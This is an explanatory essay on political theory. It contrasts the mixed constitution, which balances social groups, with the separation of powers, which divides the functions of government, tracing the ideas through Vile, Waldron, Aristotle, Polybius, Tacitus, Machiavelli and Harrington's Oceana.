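# The mixed constitution and the separation of powers: balancing social groups or dividing the functions of government

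## What is divided: social groups or functions of government

The mixed constitution and the separation of powers are two designs for a government that no one person or faction can run alone. A mixed constitution divides government among social groups. The king, the nobility and the common people each have their own institution, and important decisions need the agreement of all three. The separation of powers instead divides government by function. One body makes laws, another carries them out, and a third judges disputes under them. This design doesn't depend on which class the members of each body come from. The British and American constitutions both combine elements of the two designs. Many eighteenth-century writers argued for both without sharply distinguishing them, according to *Separation of Powers*, an introduction in a University of Chicago Press collection of documents on the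 American founding.

The mixed constitution is many centuries older than the separation of powers. The Greek historian Polybius (c. 208–118 BCE; Lane 2026, *Plato to Polybius on Constitutional Change*) used it to explain the success of the Roman Republic. In 1642, shortly before the English Civil War, Charles I answered Parliament's demands by describing England's government as a mixture of monarchy, aristocracy and democracy. Wootton, in *Liberty, Metaphor, and Mechanism*, reads this answer as the end of any claim to absolute rule. By 1648 pamphleteers who had seen both a king and a Parliament overreach were arguing that lawmaking, governing and judging belonged in separate hands. John Locke used parts of that argument in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), and Montesquieu stated it most famously in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). The phrase "checks and balances" first appears,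 as far as Wootton can find, in a book that John Adams published in 1787. American delegates drafted the federal Constitution that year, and by the summer of 1788 enough states had ratified it to bring it into force.

A mixed constitution is a government in which distinct social groups each hold enough institutional power to block the others. The older term for such a group, such as the nobles or the commons, is an estate or order, which has its own legal standing, interest and resources. Separation of functions means assigning lawmaking, executing the laws and judging to different branches of government.

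In *Constitutionalism and the Separation of Powers*, a history of both ideas first published in 1967, the political scientist M. J. C. Vile (1998) calls them logically distinct and to a considerable extent in conflict. In a thoroughly mixed constitution, for example, the nobles and the commons would both have to agree to a tax, and both might also help collect it and try people who had not paid. Each group takes part at every stage because its interests are at risk throughout. Under a strict separation of functions, the legislature passes the tax but may not collect it or try evaders, and no class as such has a right to refuse anything.

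Delruelle's *The Social « Rechtsstaat » Through the Lens of the Mixed Constitution* summarises the account of the political philosopher Richard Bellamy, who similarly distinguishes a political balance of social powers from a legal division of functions. Bellamy's account also helps explain how a king, who is one person and hardly a social group, fits into the mixed constitution. On his reading of Charles I's statement, the King stood for the apparatus of the state, the Lords for the landed nobility and the Commons for the merchant class.

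### Vile's "pure doctrine"

Few advocates of the separation of powers defined it. In *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers*, the opening chapter of the same book, Vile (1998) therefore builds a definition to measure them against and calls it the "pure doctrine". It has four elements: separate agencies, separate functions, separate persons, and a check that ought to follow from the other three.

The agencies are a legislature, an executive and a judiciary. Vile thinks that having several agencies does some good even when the same people sit in more than one. Bodies with their own procedures, colleagues and professional habits tend to develop their own interests, which make it harder for anyone to direct the whole government as a unit.

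The element about functions combines a factual claim with a recommendation. The factual claim is that every act of any government is legislative, executive or judicial, even when a single ruler does everything. The recommendation is that each agency should perform only its own function. Functions are abstract categories, distinct from what Vile calls tasks, such as keeping the peace, building roads and providing for defence. One task can easily involve all three functions. Providing roads, for example, involves passing a law about them, building them and settling disputes with farmers whose fields are in the way.

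Separation of persons is the rule that nobody may serve in more than one branch at once. Without it, the same twenty men could meet as a legislature in the morning and as a court in the afternoon, keeping the two functions distinct but controlling both. Constitutions can adopt the rule in part. In the parliamentary system that Britain developed in the nineteenth century, some people belong to both the legislature and the executive, and it matters how many do and what authority they have.

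The pure doctrine also holds that when agencies, functions and persons are all separate, each branch will restrain the others, so that no single group can control the machinery of the state. Vile considers this the doctrine's weakest point. The check is "negative", meaning that the branches restrain one another only by existing and keeping to their own work, because a branch that actively stopped another would be interfering in its function. The doctrine therefore forbids the executive to issue laws but provides no way to enforce that rule.

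Constitution-makers filled the gap with checks and balances, which are limited powers, such as a veto or impeachment, that let one branch block or discipline another. Each check deliberately breaches the separation of functions in a small way. A president who vetoes a bill, for example, takes part in lawmaking. Vile traces these checks back to mixed government, whose purpose was to give each social group the power to refuse. He uses the pure doctrine of the separation of powers only as a benchmark. Hardly anyone has held it in full and fewer have practised it, though he counts the Pennsylvania constitution of 1776 and the French constitution of 1791 among its extreme forms.

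A good deal of the confusion in this literature comes from the word "power". Vile finds writers using it in at least five ways:

- the ability to achieve certain ends through force or persuasion
- the legal authority to do certain acts
- a function (legislating, executing or judging)
- a branch or agency of government
- the people who make up a branch

The different senses of "power" are easily confused. In 1765 the jurist William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries* that "the executive power should be a branch, though not the whole, of the legislature". Here "executive power" must mean a person, because the function of carrying out laws cannot be a member of a parliament. Blackstone meant that the King, who carried out the laws, should also have a veto over new ones. Vile writes "function", "agency" or "person" wherever one of those will do, and keeps "power" for the ability to achieve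 ends.

### One constitution described both ways

Britain in the mid-eighteenth century fits both descriptions, depending on which part of it one looks at. The table follows Blackstone and two earlier writers whom Vile quotes or summarises, Sir Humphrey Mackworth (1701) and Viscount Bolingbroke (1743).

| | Lawmaking | Execution | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | Must consent; can reject a change in the law but not begin one | Sole executive: makes war and peace, commands the forces, appoints officials | Names the judges but cannot remove them at pleasure |
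| Lords | Must consent | No share; can inquire into the conduct of ministers | Final court of appeal; tries impeachments |
| Commons | Must consent; grants taxes | No share; can inquire into the conduct of ministers | No share; brings impeachments as the accuser |

The lawmaking column shows a mixed constitution. King, Lords and Commons all had to agree, and Blackstone held that anything enacted by only one or two of them was no statute. The columns for execution and judging look much more like a separation of functions, with the King executing and the Lords giving final judgement. Historians call the theory behind this mix of shared lawmaking and separate functions the balanced constitution. Vile calls it a "partial separation of functions".

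The fit is rough in places. The ordinary judges have no row because the theory divided power among a king, an aristocracy and a people, and the judges were none of these. Vile thinks this is why writers of the period assigned the judicial function to the House of Lords, even as the judges were becoming independent. The meaning of "estate" also varied. Charles I's statement of 1642 described a balance between "the three estates", apparently counting himself as one, but Blackstone counted the bishops, the lay lords and the commons as the three, with the King separate and at their head.

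The table also shows the powers the theory assigned to each body, which were not always the powers it had in practice. Ministers of the time built majorities in the Commons by bribing voters and members, so the King's government often had more influence over lawmaking than the veto alone gave it.

### Separating, dispersing and checking

Vile's definition includes the check that separation should produce, which the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron would leave out. Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, argues that people use "separation of powers" for several principles with different purposes, and remarks in a footnote that Vile "spoils things a bit" by adding the check to an otherwise fine definition. For Waldron, the separation of powers is only the separation of functions. The division of power is a different principle, a warning against letting too much political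 power collect in any one person, group or agency. Checks and balances are another, and require one power-holder to agree to what another does, or allow one to veto the other.

A modern regulatory agency that writes rules and also decides cases under them violates the separation of functions. It can still satisfy someone who only wants power dispersed, because an agency can hold a share of power as well as a court can. It can also check other institutions equally well. Waldron writes that the dispersal or the checking is what matters for those purposes, and that the classification of the powers is irrelevant.

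Functions can also be separate while one branch dominates. Locke held that the legislature was supreme, and Vile treats this as the main objection to counting him as a supporter of the separation of powers. Vile answers the objection by showing that Locke put real limits on the legislature and gave the executive some independence. But he accepts its premise, that the complete subordination of one branch to another would be inconsistent with the doctrine. Waldron rejects that premise. He argues that Locke's legislature, though supreme, had no business trying cases or executing laws, so the functions stayed separate, and a complaint about its supremacy must really be about the dispersal of power or about checks. On a narrow reading of "separation of powers", Waldron seems right. Vile's wider reading is closer to how most people have used the phrase, but Waldron does not much mind how they use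 it as long as they can see the separate considerations it covers.

Waldron argues that the purpose of separating functions is to make government proceed in steps, not to make anyone weaker. Before the state does anything to a particular person, a legislature must have laid down a general rule for everyone, and a court must have found that this person's conduct falls under it. He thinks this would be worth having even if the court never restrained the legislature.

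The mixed constitution is not one of Waldron's principles, but they are enough to classify it. It disperses power and gives each holder a check on the others, and it can do both without separating the functions of government at all.

### Concentrated power

Supporters of both designs have mostly feared concentrated power, the ability of one person or united group to get its way without anyone else's consent. Waldron suggests several reasons for this fear, including that a fallible or corrupt official with less power can do less damage, and that citizens who get no satisfaction from one centre of power can turn to another.

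The holder can also be an assembly. During the 1640s the Long Parliament, which had gone to war with Charles I over his use of power, governed through many committees that confiscated property, summoned people and dealt with them summarily. Vile describes how some of its strongest supporters became its strongest critics. The definition needs the word "united" because size alone does not determine whether a body fits it. An assembly of five hundred whose members must bargain before anything passes is very different from one of the same size with a disciplined majority, even if both have the same legal authority.

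A person's consent can be necessary in law or in fact, a distinction that corresponds to two of Vile's five senses of "power". One is legal authority, which a person holds through an office. A judge can send someone to prison because the law attaches that authority to the post, and loses it on retiring. The other is ability, which people can get from wealth, arms or numbers whatever their legal position. A banker whose loans the treasury depends on can obstruct a ruler without holding any post, and so can a commander whose troops are loyal to him personally, or a crowd large enough to bring a city to a halt. Their leverage is whatever they can withhold that the ruler needs, whether money, labour, arms or obedience.

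The same person often holds both kinds of power. A great landowner in the House of Lords had a vote there as well as rents and tenants, and abolishing the House would have taken away only the vote. Command of an army, by contrast, is only formal authority until the soldiers obey.

A separation of functions distributes the authority of offices but does not change who has wealth, arms or strength of numbers. A mixed constitution gives offices to groups that already have some of these resources, so that, at least in principle, those with the legal right to refuse also have the practical ability to do so.

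## The mixed constitution in Greece and Rome

Aristotle, in the fourth century BCE, and Polybius, about two hundred years later, praised mixed regimes but meant different things by mixing. Aristotle wanted a city to blend the rules of oligarchy with those of democracy until rich and poor could both accept the result. Polybius described states whose parts stay separate and block one another. Chaipumee's *The Roman Republic as Polybius’ and Cicero’s Model for the Mixed Regime* treats these as two traditions, the Plato-Aristotelian and the Polybian.

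### Aristotle's polity

Most Greek cities in Aristotle's time had either an oligarchy, in which the rich governed, or a democracy, in which the poor majority did. In Book IV of the *Politics* he puts this down partly to the way the two classes fought. Whichever side won treated control of the city as its prize and set up its own kind of regime. His alternative is the polity, a fusion of oligarchy and democracy, and he gives three ways to make one:

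- Combine the laws of both. Oligarchies fined the rich for failing to serve as judges and paid the poor nothing for serving. Democracies paid the poor and did not fine the rich. A polity does both, which gives each class a reason to turn up.
- Take the midpoint. Oligarchies set a high property qualification for the assembly, and democracies set a low one or none. A polity sets a moderate one.
- Take one rule from each. Greeks thought of election as oligarchic and of choosing officials by lot as democratic. They also thought a property qualification oligarchic and its absence democratic. A polity can elect its officials but let citizens stand whatever they own.

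Aristotle's test of a good mixture is that people can call the same constitution a democracy or an oligarchy. Sparta came close. It was democratic in that the sons of rich and poor had the same upbringing, everyone ate the same food at the common tables, and the people elected the council of elders and could themselves serve as ephors, the powerful annual magistrates. But, as in an oligarchy, the Spartans filled no office by lot, and only a few men could impose death or exile. Aristotle wants every class to be willing to keep such a constitution. He does not think majority support is enough to make it safe, because a bad regime can have that too.

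Aristotle is most hopeful about cities with a large middle class. He thinks the very rich never learn to obey and the very poor never learn to command, so a city with nobody in between becomes one of masters and slaves. The rich and the poor also distrust each other too much to take turns in office, but people in the middle can arbitrate between them. He admits that few cities had a large enough middle class.

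Lane calls Aristotle's kind of mixing passive, in contrast to the active counterbalancing in Polybius. In Aristotle's law courts, for example, rich and poor judges sit together under the same rules, and neither class has a body of its own that can refuse consent. If one class grew strong enough to repeal the fines or the pay, none of the three methods would stop it. Aristotle relies on a balance of strength outside the institutions. The people who want the constitution to last must be stronger than those who don't, counting numbers as well as wealth, birth and education. His polity is therefore not a mixed constitution in the stricter sense, in which each group can block the others.

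### Why Polybius thought simple regimes decay

Polybius was a politician from the Achaean League, a federation of Greek cities. The Romans took him to Italy as a hostage after they defeated Macedon in 168 BCE, and he stayed for sixteen years. According to the historian Frank Walbank's *A Greek Looks at Rome* (1998), he planned a work there to explain how Rome had come to rule almost the whole known world in fifty-three years. In Book 6 of this work, the *Histories*, Polybius treats the constitution as the chief cause of any state's success or failure. He recognises three good simple forms (kingship, aristocracy and democracy) and a corrupt version of each (tyranny, oligarchy and mob-rule).

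These follow one another in a cycle, which begins after a flood or famine destroys most of humanity and all its arts. The survivors' descendants herd together like animals and follow the strongest man. As they develop ideas of gratitude and justice, they start to obey him because they approve of his judgement, and his rule becomes a kingship. The early kings live much like everyone else. Their heirs, born to safety and plenty, want special clothes, finer food and any lover they please, and their subjects come to hate them. The noblest citizens lead a revolt, and the grateful people hand them the government.

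The sons of these aristocrats have never known misfortune or equality, and they turn to greed and debauchery. The people kill or banish them and, no longer trusting either one man or a few to rule, govern themselves. This works well while some of them still remember the oligarchy. The grandchildren of the democracy's founders take freedom for granted, and the richest begin to buy popular favour. The people get used to living at others' expense. A bold leader, too poor to have won office, then leads them into massacre and plunder, and they end up under a master again.

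Each regime decays in much the same way, when the founders' heirs do not remember what the founders were escaping from. Polybius compares the fault in each form to rust in iron or woodworm in timber, which destroys the material from inside even if nothing outside harms it. Walbank, following the historian Wilfried Nippel, notes that changes in the relative strength of social groups play no part in this, although they do in Aristotle. The people overthrow the rulers every time because the rulers have become corrupt.

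Polybius presents the mixed constitution as a way to slow political decay. He credits Sparta's to Lycurgus, its legendary lawgiver, who foresaw this decay and combined the good features of all three forms of government. The kings behaved because they feared the commons, and the commons respected the kings because they feared the elders, who could support the weaker side. The Romans, he says, reached the same result without a plan, through many struggles, by choosing the better course after each disaster. The idea of counterweights is probably older than Polybius. Lane points to a text attributed to the philosopher Archytas, perhaps from the late fourth century BCE, in which Sparta's rulers restrain any among them who take more than their share.

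### How consuls, senate and people could obstruct one another

Polybius describes Rome at the time of its defeat by Hannibal at Cannae in 216 BCE. He claims that even a Roman could not have said for certain whether the state was a monarchy, an aristocracy or a democracy, because the answer depended on which part one looked at.

The two consuls, who held office for a year, seemed like kings. In the city, they directed public business, gave orders to every other magistrate except the tribunes, brought urgent matters before the senate and put proposals to the popular assemblies. In war, they could levy troops, make demands on the allies, appoint officers, punish anyone under their command and spend public money.

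The senate made Rome look like an aristocracy, and many Greek cities and kings believed it was one, because they dealt only with the senate. The senate sent and received embassies. It controlled the treasury, whose officials needed its decree for every payment except those to the consuls, and it granted the money for public works, the largest item of spending. It also had jurisdiction over treason, conspiracy, poisoning and assassination in Italy.

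The people elected the magistrates, passed or rejected laws, decided on war and peace, and ratified treaties. Only they could try a citizen on a capital charge. Polybius stresses their control of honours and punishments, which he considers the only bonds that hold a society together.

He then goes through what each part could do to the others:

| | Held by the consuls | Held by the senate | Held by the people |
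|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on the consuls | – | Can withhold supplies, replace a commander after his year, or refuse him a triumph | Can reject his peace terms; hear his account of his actions when he leaves office |
| Checks on the senate | Polybius names none | – | Must confirm its inquiries into capital crimes; vote on laws that would cut senators' powers or property; one tribune can stop it deciding or even meeting |
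| Checks on the people | Command every citizen on campaign | Can ease or enforce public contracts; its members judge most large civil cases | – |

The tribunes in the table were officials whom the common people, the plebs, elected to protect them. Polybius says they always had to act as the people decreed. The contracts covered building and repairs as well as the right to run harbours, mines and public land. So many citizens bought them, invested in them or guaranteed them that, by his account, almost everyone had an interest. The senate could give a contractor more time, reduce what he owed after an accident, or release him from the contract, so citizens were wary of opposing it.

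Polybius says that each part of the constitution can hamper the others, but he mentions nothing that a consul could do to an uncooperative senate. Perhaps a consul could have delayed the business he was supposed to bring before it, though Polybius does not present this as a check.

The consuls' own dependence is much clearer. A consul leading an army overseas can demand obedience from his soldiers and spend public money through the quaestor, the treasury official who travels with him. But Polybius says that no grain, clothing or pay can reach the legions without the senate's consent. If the war outlasts the consul's year in office, the senate decides whether he keeps the command or hands it to a successor, who may then get the credit. If he wins, he needs the senate's consent and money to hold a triumph, the procession that displays a general's achievements to the city. The people can reject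 the peace he has negotiated, and he must answer to them when he leaves office.

Most of these checks work only on a general who means to come home and cares about his reputation there. The senate's control of supplies can restrain even one who doesn't, because his army has to eat, but he would no longer need the senate's supplies if he could feed and pay his men from plunder.

Polybius's general argument has four steps:

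1. Each part will try to dominate if it can, especially in times of peace and prosperity.
2. Each part needs the cooperation of others to carry out its plans, so they can obstruct it.
3. Each part knows this and fears obstruction.
4. Each part therefore keeps to its place, and none becomes supreme.

He adds that a foreign threat has the opposite effect. The parts then compete to help, and the state becomes almost irresistible.

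Fear of obstruction restrains a part of the government only if the threat is believable. If the senate cut off supplies to a consul's army, it would be starving Rome's own soldiers, possibly with Hannibal nearby, so an ambitious consul might guess that it would not dare. The argument also assumes that the parts want different things, since a consul who agrees with the senate loses nothing by depending on it.

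### Three social groups or two?

The consuls and the senate often wanted the same things because they came from the same elite. Senators, as Lane notes, had already held high elected office, and they kept their seats for life. A consul commanded for a year and then went back to being one senator among several hundred. When the senate refused him a triumph, nobles were disciplining one of their own. This is a useful check on concentrated power because it stops a single nobleman from getting his way, but it gives the people no protection against nobles who agree with one another.

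The popular element of Rome's constitution was also less democratic than Polybius suggested. In the surviving text, he does not mention that Roman voting procedures favoured the wealthy, an omission Lane considers typical of a Greek looking at Rome. An assembly's decision could therefore reflect the wishes of richer citizens more than those of the majority. The tribunes are better evidence than the assemblies that the plebs were a separate force. Rome seems to have had three institutions but only two social groups. Lane reports that John Adams thought neither Rome nor Sparta had a true balance, because that would have required each of the three orders to have its own veto.

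Polybius undermines the idea of an even balance when he compares Rome with Carthage, which had once had a similar constitution. He says that by the time of the war with Hannibal, the masses had the most influence over deliberation at Carthage, while the senate still did at Rome. In his view, Rome won because its best men were making the decisions. Walbank's early paper *Polybius on the Roman Constitution* (1943) observes that this passage ties Rome's peak to the senate's predominance rather than to the mixture.

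The French historian Claude Nicolet went further and argued that Polybius really thought of Rome as an aristocracy, since he elsewhere describes the general Scipio Africanus as pursuing fame in an "aristocratic state". Walbank rejected this in 1998. He argued that the remark was meant to contrast Scipio with a Greek leader who had pursued fame in a democracy, and that it should count for less than Polybius's long, careful account of the mixed constitution. He added that deliberation is the senate's proper job in a mixed constitution at its best.

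I think most readers of Book 6 would agree that Walbank has the stronger argument, since Polybius would hardly have written so much about the checks if they did not matter to him.

Walbank concedes, though, that the comparison with Carthage shows that Polybius wanted true power to lie with the senate. It was supposed to lead, but the other parts of the constitution were supposed to be able to stop it.

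### Decline, and Tacitus's doubt

Polybius expected the Roman constitution to decay eventually. Near the end of Book 6 he predicts that when a state has survived great dangers and has no rivals left, life will become more extravagant and competition for office fiercer. Some politicians will anger the people by their greed, and others will flatter them to win votes. In the end the people will refuse to obey their leaders or even to be their equals, and will demand the largest share of everything for themselves. They will call the result freedom and democracy, but Polybius calls it mob-rule. Walbank thinks Polybius was describing what he saw around him, because a later book of the *Histories* dates the spread of extravagance at Rome to the arrival of Macedonian wealth after 168 BCE.

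This prediction is hard to reconcile with Polybius's account of the checks. He says that when prosperity makes one part of the state arrogant, the other parts push it back into place, yet he predicts that prosperity will make the people arrogant and that nobody will manage to restrain them. Some scholars have concluded that he changed his mind and revised the book. In 1943 Walbank offered a simpler answer to this particular conflict, arguing that the checks explain how the constitution stays stable in its prime, and that Polybius never says the prime is permanent. In the later article Walbank calls the mixed constitution "a kind of brake" on the cycle.

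That removes the contradiction but weakens the argument. The third step, in which each part fears obstruction, becomes a fact about Romans of a certain period, and it can stop being true. Walbank also finds a confusion that he does not think anyone has resolved. Polybius says that states, like living things, are born, grow, reach a prime and die, but his cycle repeats and has several high points rather than a single prime.

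Tacitus, writing when emperors had long ruled Rome, was more sceptical of the mixed constitution. In *Annals* Book IV, he apologises for his dreary subject, since earlier historians could write about great wars and quarrels between consuls and tribunes, while he had to record accusations and the ruin of innocent people. He says that every state is ruled by the people, the aristocracy or single individuals, and that a government combining them is "easier to praise than bring about" and can scarcely last if it does come about.

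Tacitus doubted that anyone could create a mixed constitution or that one would last long, but he gave no argument for either doubt. The evidence on how long such governments last is mixed. Walbank infers that Polybius dated Rome's mixed constitution from about 450 BCE, and Polybius put its best period in the war with Hannibal, more than two centuries later, which is a long time for an ancient government. The doubt about creating one is harder to answer. Polybius knew of two ways it could happen, through a lawgiver of almost superhuman foresight or through a long series of lucky escapes, and a city cannot simply choose either.

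### Machiavelli on conflict

Many admirers of Rome have thought that a mixed constitution needs harmony. Cicero, who drew on Polybius, imagined the elements working together under the guidance of the leading men. Chaipumee sees this as complementing Polybius's checks. Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine official and writer, took nearly the opposite view in his *Discourses on Livy*, published in 1531, after his death.

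Machiavelli retells the cycle of regimes and agrees that a mixture lasts longer than any simple form. He doubts that many states last long enough to go round the cycle more than once, because a better-governed neighbour is likely to conquer them first. He mainly changes the account of how Rome acquired its mixture. After the Romans expelled their last kings, the Tarquins, they had consuls and a senate but no institution for the people. While the Tarquins were still alive, the nobles treated the plebs kindly because they feared the plebs might side with the exiled family. Once the Tarquins were dead, the nobles began to insult and injure the plebs. After much disorder, the Romans created the tribunes, who gave the nobles something to fear again.

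Fear acts as a restraint here, as it does in Polybius, but the people had to fight for the institution that produced it. Machiavelli concludes from this that in every republic the nobles and the people want different things, and that all the laws that favour freedom come from the conflict between them. He rejects the view that Rome was merely disorderly, saying that in the more than three hundred years between the Tarquins and the Gracchi, two reforming tribunes of the late second century BCE, these quarrels sent no more than eight or ten citizens into exile and led to very few deaths. The crowds shouted, shut their shops, walked out of the city or refused to enrol as soldiers, and the senate gave them part of what they asked for.

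Machiavelli's count conveniently stops before the time of the Gracchi, when, as he says himself, the same disputes destroyed Roman freedom. Conflict alone therefore cannot explain why the earlier centuries went well. Part of his answer is that conflict needs a legal outlet. During a famine the nobleman Coriolanus urged the senate to withhold grain from the plebs until they gave up the powers they had won. A crowd would have killed him as he left the senate house if the tribunes had not summoned him to answer a formal charge. Machiavelli argues that a lynching would have started a feud between factions, whereas a trial did the republic little harm even if it wronged Coriolanus.

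Machiavelli also asks whether the nobles or the people are the better guardians of freedom. The nobles want to dominate, and the people mostly want not to be dominated, so the people have less reason to abuse the role. He takes the case for the nobles seriously. Sparta and Venice, which trusted the nobles, stayed free for longer than Rome. In Rome, the tribunes wanted both consuls to be plebeians, then sought the other high offices, and the people eventually backed Marius, a general whose rise helped to ruin the republic. Machiavelli still thinks that people who fear losing power usually cause more trouble than people who want to gain it, partly because they have more means to do so.

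Machiavelli's preference for Rome depends on what a republic is for. Rome could have been quieter if it had kept the plebs out of its wars, like Venice, or kept foreigners out and its population small, like Sparta. It did neither because it wanted an empire, which required a large, armed people who could not be managed at will. Machiavelli allows that the Spartan or Venetian model might be better for a republic content to stay small, but he does not believe events would let it stay that way. He therefore advises tolerating the quarrels between the nobles and the plebs.

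## Harrington: the distribution of property beneath the institutions

Machiavelli praised the quarrels between Rome's nobles and plebs but never fully explained why similar quarrels destroyed the republic in the time of the Gracchi. James Harrington, in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), explained it by who owned the land. Rome's agrarian laws promised conquered land to the people, but the nobles kept much of it, grew rich, and gradually bought up the shares the people had received. By the time the Gracchi noticed, Harrington argued, the people were too weak to take the land back.

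Harrington was a republican, but he had been a friend of Charles I and attended him in captivity. He wrote *Oceana* after the King's execution, when England had no settled replacement for the monarchy. The Oceana of the title is a thinly disguised England. According to the editor's introduction to *The Political Writings of James Harrington*, he hoped that Oliver Cromwell, who then ruled the country, would use the book as a guide to founding a new government, but Cromwell did not do so.

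### Three distributions of land

Harrington separates authority, which comes from wisdom and other qualities of mind, from power, which comes from riches. People have to eat, so a man without bread will serve whoever feeds him, and someone who feeds a whole people rules them. Since most countries live off their land, the form of government follows the ownership of land. He gives three cases:

- One person owns all the land, or outweighs the people by about three parts in four. The natural government is an absolute monarchy, as in Turkey, where only the sultan could own land.
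- A nobility, with or without the clergy, outweighs the people in the same proportion. The natural government is a mixed monarchy, as in Spain, Poland and, until recently, England.
- The people own the land, divided so that no one person or small group outweighs them. The natural government is a commonwealth, or republic.

Harrington does not explain why the threshold is three-quarters, and he gives no figure for the third case.

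Force can sustain a government that does not match the ownership of land. Harrington calls such a government tyranny under a prince, oligarchy under a few, and anarchy under the people. He expects all three to be short-lived unless the rulers redistribute the land to match their rule, because otherwise the existing landowners will eventually overthrow them.

Harrington thinks an even split of property is worse, because both sides have the means to go on fighting. If the nobles and the people each own about half, one side must "eat out" the other, as the people did in Athens and the nobles did in Rome. If a prince and the people each own about half, as he thinks happened under the Roman emperors, both suffer repeated slaughter.

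Harrington's argument is a serious problem for the mixed constitution. Polybius expected groups that could obstruct one another to keep to their places, but Harrington expected groups of nearly equal strength to fight. He called England's old balance of king, nobles and people a "wrestling-match" that the stronger side won. His remedy was to let the people own so much more property than any rival that nobody could hope to overpower them, and then to divide the work of government among bodies they elected.

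### Why land meant soldiers

Thomas Hobbes had argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that agreements are only words unless a sword enforces them. Harrington replied that a sword is only cold iron without a hand to hold it. The hand is an army, which he calls "a beast that has a great belly, and must be fed". The sultan fed his cavalry by granting them land for life, so they depended on him. A king whose nobles fed the army from their own estates had to keep his bargains with them.

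According to Harrington, about 250 lords and senior clergy in England after the Norman Conquest held some 60,000 knights' fees, units of land that carried a duty of military service. These supplied 60,000 men, the kingdom's whole army. He infers that nobody else can have owned much, though he admits that no one knows what a knight's fee was worth.

Henry VII, who owed his crown to the nobles and feared they might take it away, weakened them in three ways. One law required farmhouses with twenty acres or more to keep enough land to support a farmer of some substance. These farmers made good infantry but no longer depended on a lord. Another law stopped nobles from keeping bands of armed followers, which cost them their cavalry and officers. A third made it easier to sell estates, and nobles who had taken up expensive lives at court sold theirs. Henry VIII dissolved the abbeys, which put still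 more land within the people's reach. By the time Charles I quarrelled with the Commons, the nobles were too weak to stand between them. Harrington concludes that the collapse of the old government caused the Civil War rather than resulting from it.

Harrington's account explains a good deal, but he fitted it to events that had already happened and gives no figures for how much land changed hands each time.

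Harrington also explains why a victorious general could not simply rule England through his soldiers. To give them land, he would have to take it from a great many small owners, many of whom had been on his side. Paying them from taxes would be like picking plums from trees rooted in other men's ground, and the owners would come to hate him. Harrington thought no army could live that way for long, except in a province controlled from a stronger country.

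### The agrarian law

An agrarian law, in Harrington's sense, fixes the distribution of land so that the government built on it can last. Harrington sets the limit for England at land yielding £2,000 a year. Anyone who already owns more keeps his land, but if he has more than one son, the law restricts how he can leave it. He must divide it equally if that would give each son more than £2,000 a year. Otherwise, the eldest may receive no more than £2,000 a year. Nobody may acquire land that would take him over the limit except by lawful inheritance, and anyone who breaks the law forfeits the excess to the state. The law also limits most dowries to £1,500, which Harrington hopes will lead people to marry for love. In Scotland the limit on land is £500 a year, low enough to break the power of the nobility there.

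Harrington stages a debate on the law. The law's main opponent, Philautus, who is heir to £10,000 a year and has four younger brothers, says it will ruin families and discourage industry. The lawgiver, Lord Archon, replies that the family has four votes for the law and one against. An equal division of the estate would give each brother £2,000 a year. Lord Archon also says that people will not stop working, because there is no general limit on money. He supposes that at most 300 people own more land than the limit allows.

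The law is therefore meant to preserve a distribution that Harrington believed already existed. He calculates that England's land would make 5,000 estates of £2,000 a year, so under the law it could never fall into fewer than 5,000 hands. Even if only 5,000 people owned all the land, he argues, they would keep the republic, because repealing the law would mean agreeing to rob one another, a king would cost them money, and they would need the rest of the people as soldiers.

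A minimum of 5,000 landowners is not very reassuring. Harrington's figures for parish elections imply about 500,000 male citizens aged thirty or over, so the landowners would be 1 percent of them. David Hume, in *Idea of a Perfect Commonwealth* (1752), points out that Poland had more than 10,000 nobles and that they oppressed the people anyway, because power stayed in the same families. Harrington used Poland as an example of government by the few. He thought it almost impossible that England's land would ever fall into only 5,000 hands, but the law would not prevent it. The law protects much better against a single great landlord than against a landowning class.

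Hume also doubted that anyone could enforce the law. Rich Romans had hidden their land under other people's names, and he expected the English to do the same and eventually to stop hiding it at all.

### Dividing and choosing

Widespread landownership would not stop elected rulers from making laws for their own benefit. Harrington's answer comes from the example of two girls sharing a cake. One cuts it, and the other chooses a piece. The first girl does best by cutting the cake in half, because her friend will take the larger piece of any unequal division. This works even if neither girl cares about fairness, as long as both want as much cake as possible and value the same parts of it.

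Harrington imagines twenty men forming a commonwealth. About a third of them, say six, will turn out to be wiser than the rest. These six debate a question and propose an answer, which the other fourteen accept or reject. He treats debating as a kind of dividing, because it separates one reason from another. If the six could also decide, they would be like a girl who cuts a cake and also chooses the first piece, and who might as well keep all of it. Harrington says that although the few may have the wisdom, only the whole people have the interest of the whole. A third body, the magistracy, carries out the laws and answers to the people for how it does so.

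*The Validity of Bicameralism* (O'Brien, 2019), which compares Harrington with Jeremy Bentham, identifies the Rump as the government Harrington most objected to. The Rump was the remnant of the Commons that sat from 1649 to 1653 after abolishing both the monarchy and the House of Lords, which left a single chamber both to propose laws and to choose among them.

### How Oceana would work

In Oceana, male citizens aged thirty or over meet in their parishes each year and elect a fifth of their number as deputies. Servants are not citizens. Further elections follow at higher levels, up to fifty large districts called tribes. Every year each tribe sends two knights to the Senate and seven deputies to the popular assembly for three-year terms, so the Senate has 300 members and the assembly 1,050, and a third of each leaves every year. Under this system, which Harrington calls rotation, members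 must then spend as long out of office as they spent in it.

Harrington adapts the ballot from Venice. Voters draw lots to decide who nominates the candidates, then elect them by secret vote. In a small parish, each voter draws a ball from an urn, and the man who draws the gold one proposes names. The others vote by dropping a linen pellet into a box with a white side for yes and a green side for no. Linen makes no noise, so nobody can hear which side a voter has chosen, and a candidate "neither knows whom to thank, nor whom to challenge".

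The Senate elects the chief magistrates from among its own members. The most important is the strategus, who presides over the Senate and commands the army if it marches. Committees of senators handle affairs of state, war, religion and trade. In an emergency, the Council of War and nine more senators can rule together as dictator for three months.

The assembly votes without debating. Harrington thought that popular debate had ruined Athens and caused Rome's turmoil, and that Sparta lasted because its assembly only voted. He let the Council of War execute anyone who tried to introduce debate into a popular assembly, with no right of appeal.

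### Where a law differs from a cake

In Harrington's example, the girl who chooses can take the larger piece of cake, but an assembly voting on a law can only accept or reject it whole. Suppose a law would create ten units of benefit that nobody would get without it, and the senators propose to give nine to their friends and one to everyone else. The assembly is better off accepting, whereas a girl choosing between the same two pieces would take the nine. Members of the assembly might still refuse in the hope of a better offer, and this threat gives them some bargaining power, but it does not force the senators to propose an equal division. Rotation helps a little more, since senators will soon be ordinary citizens living under the laws they proposed.

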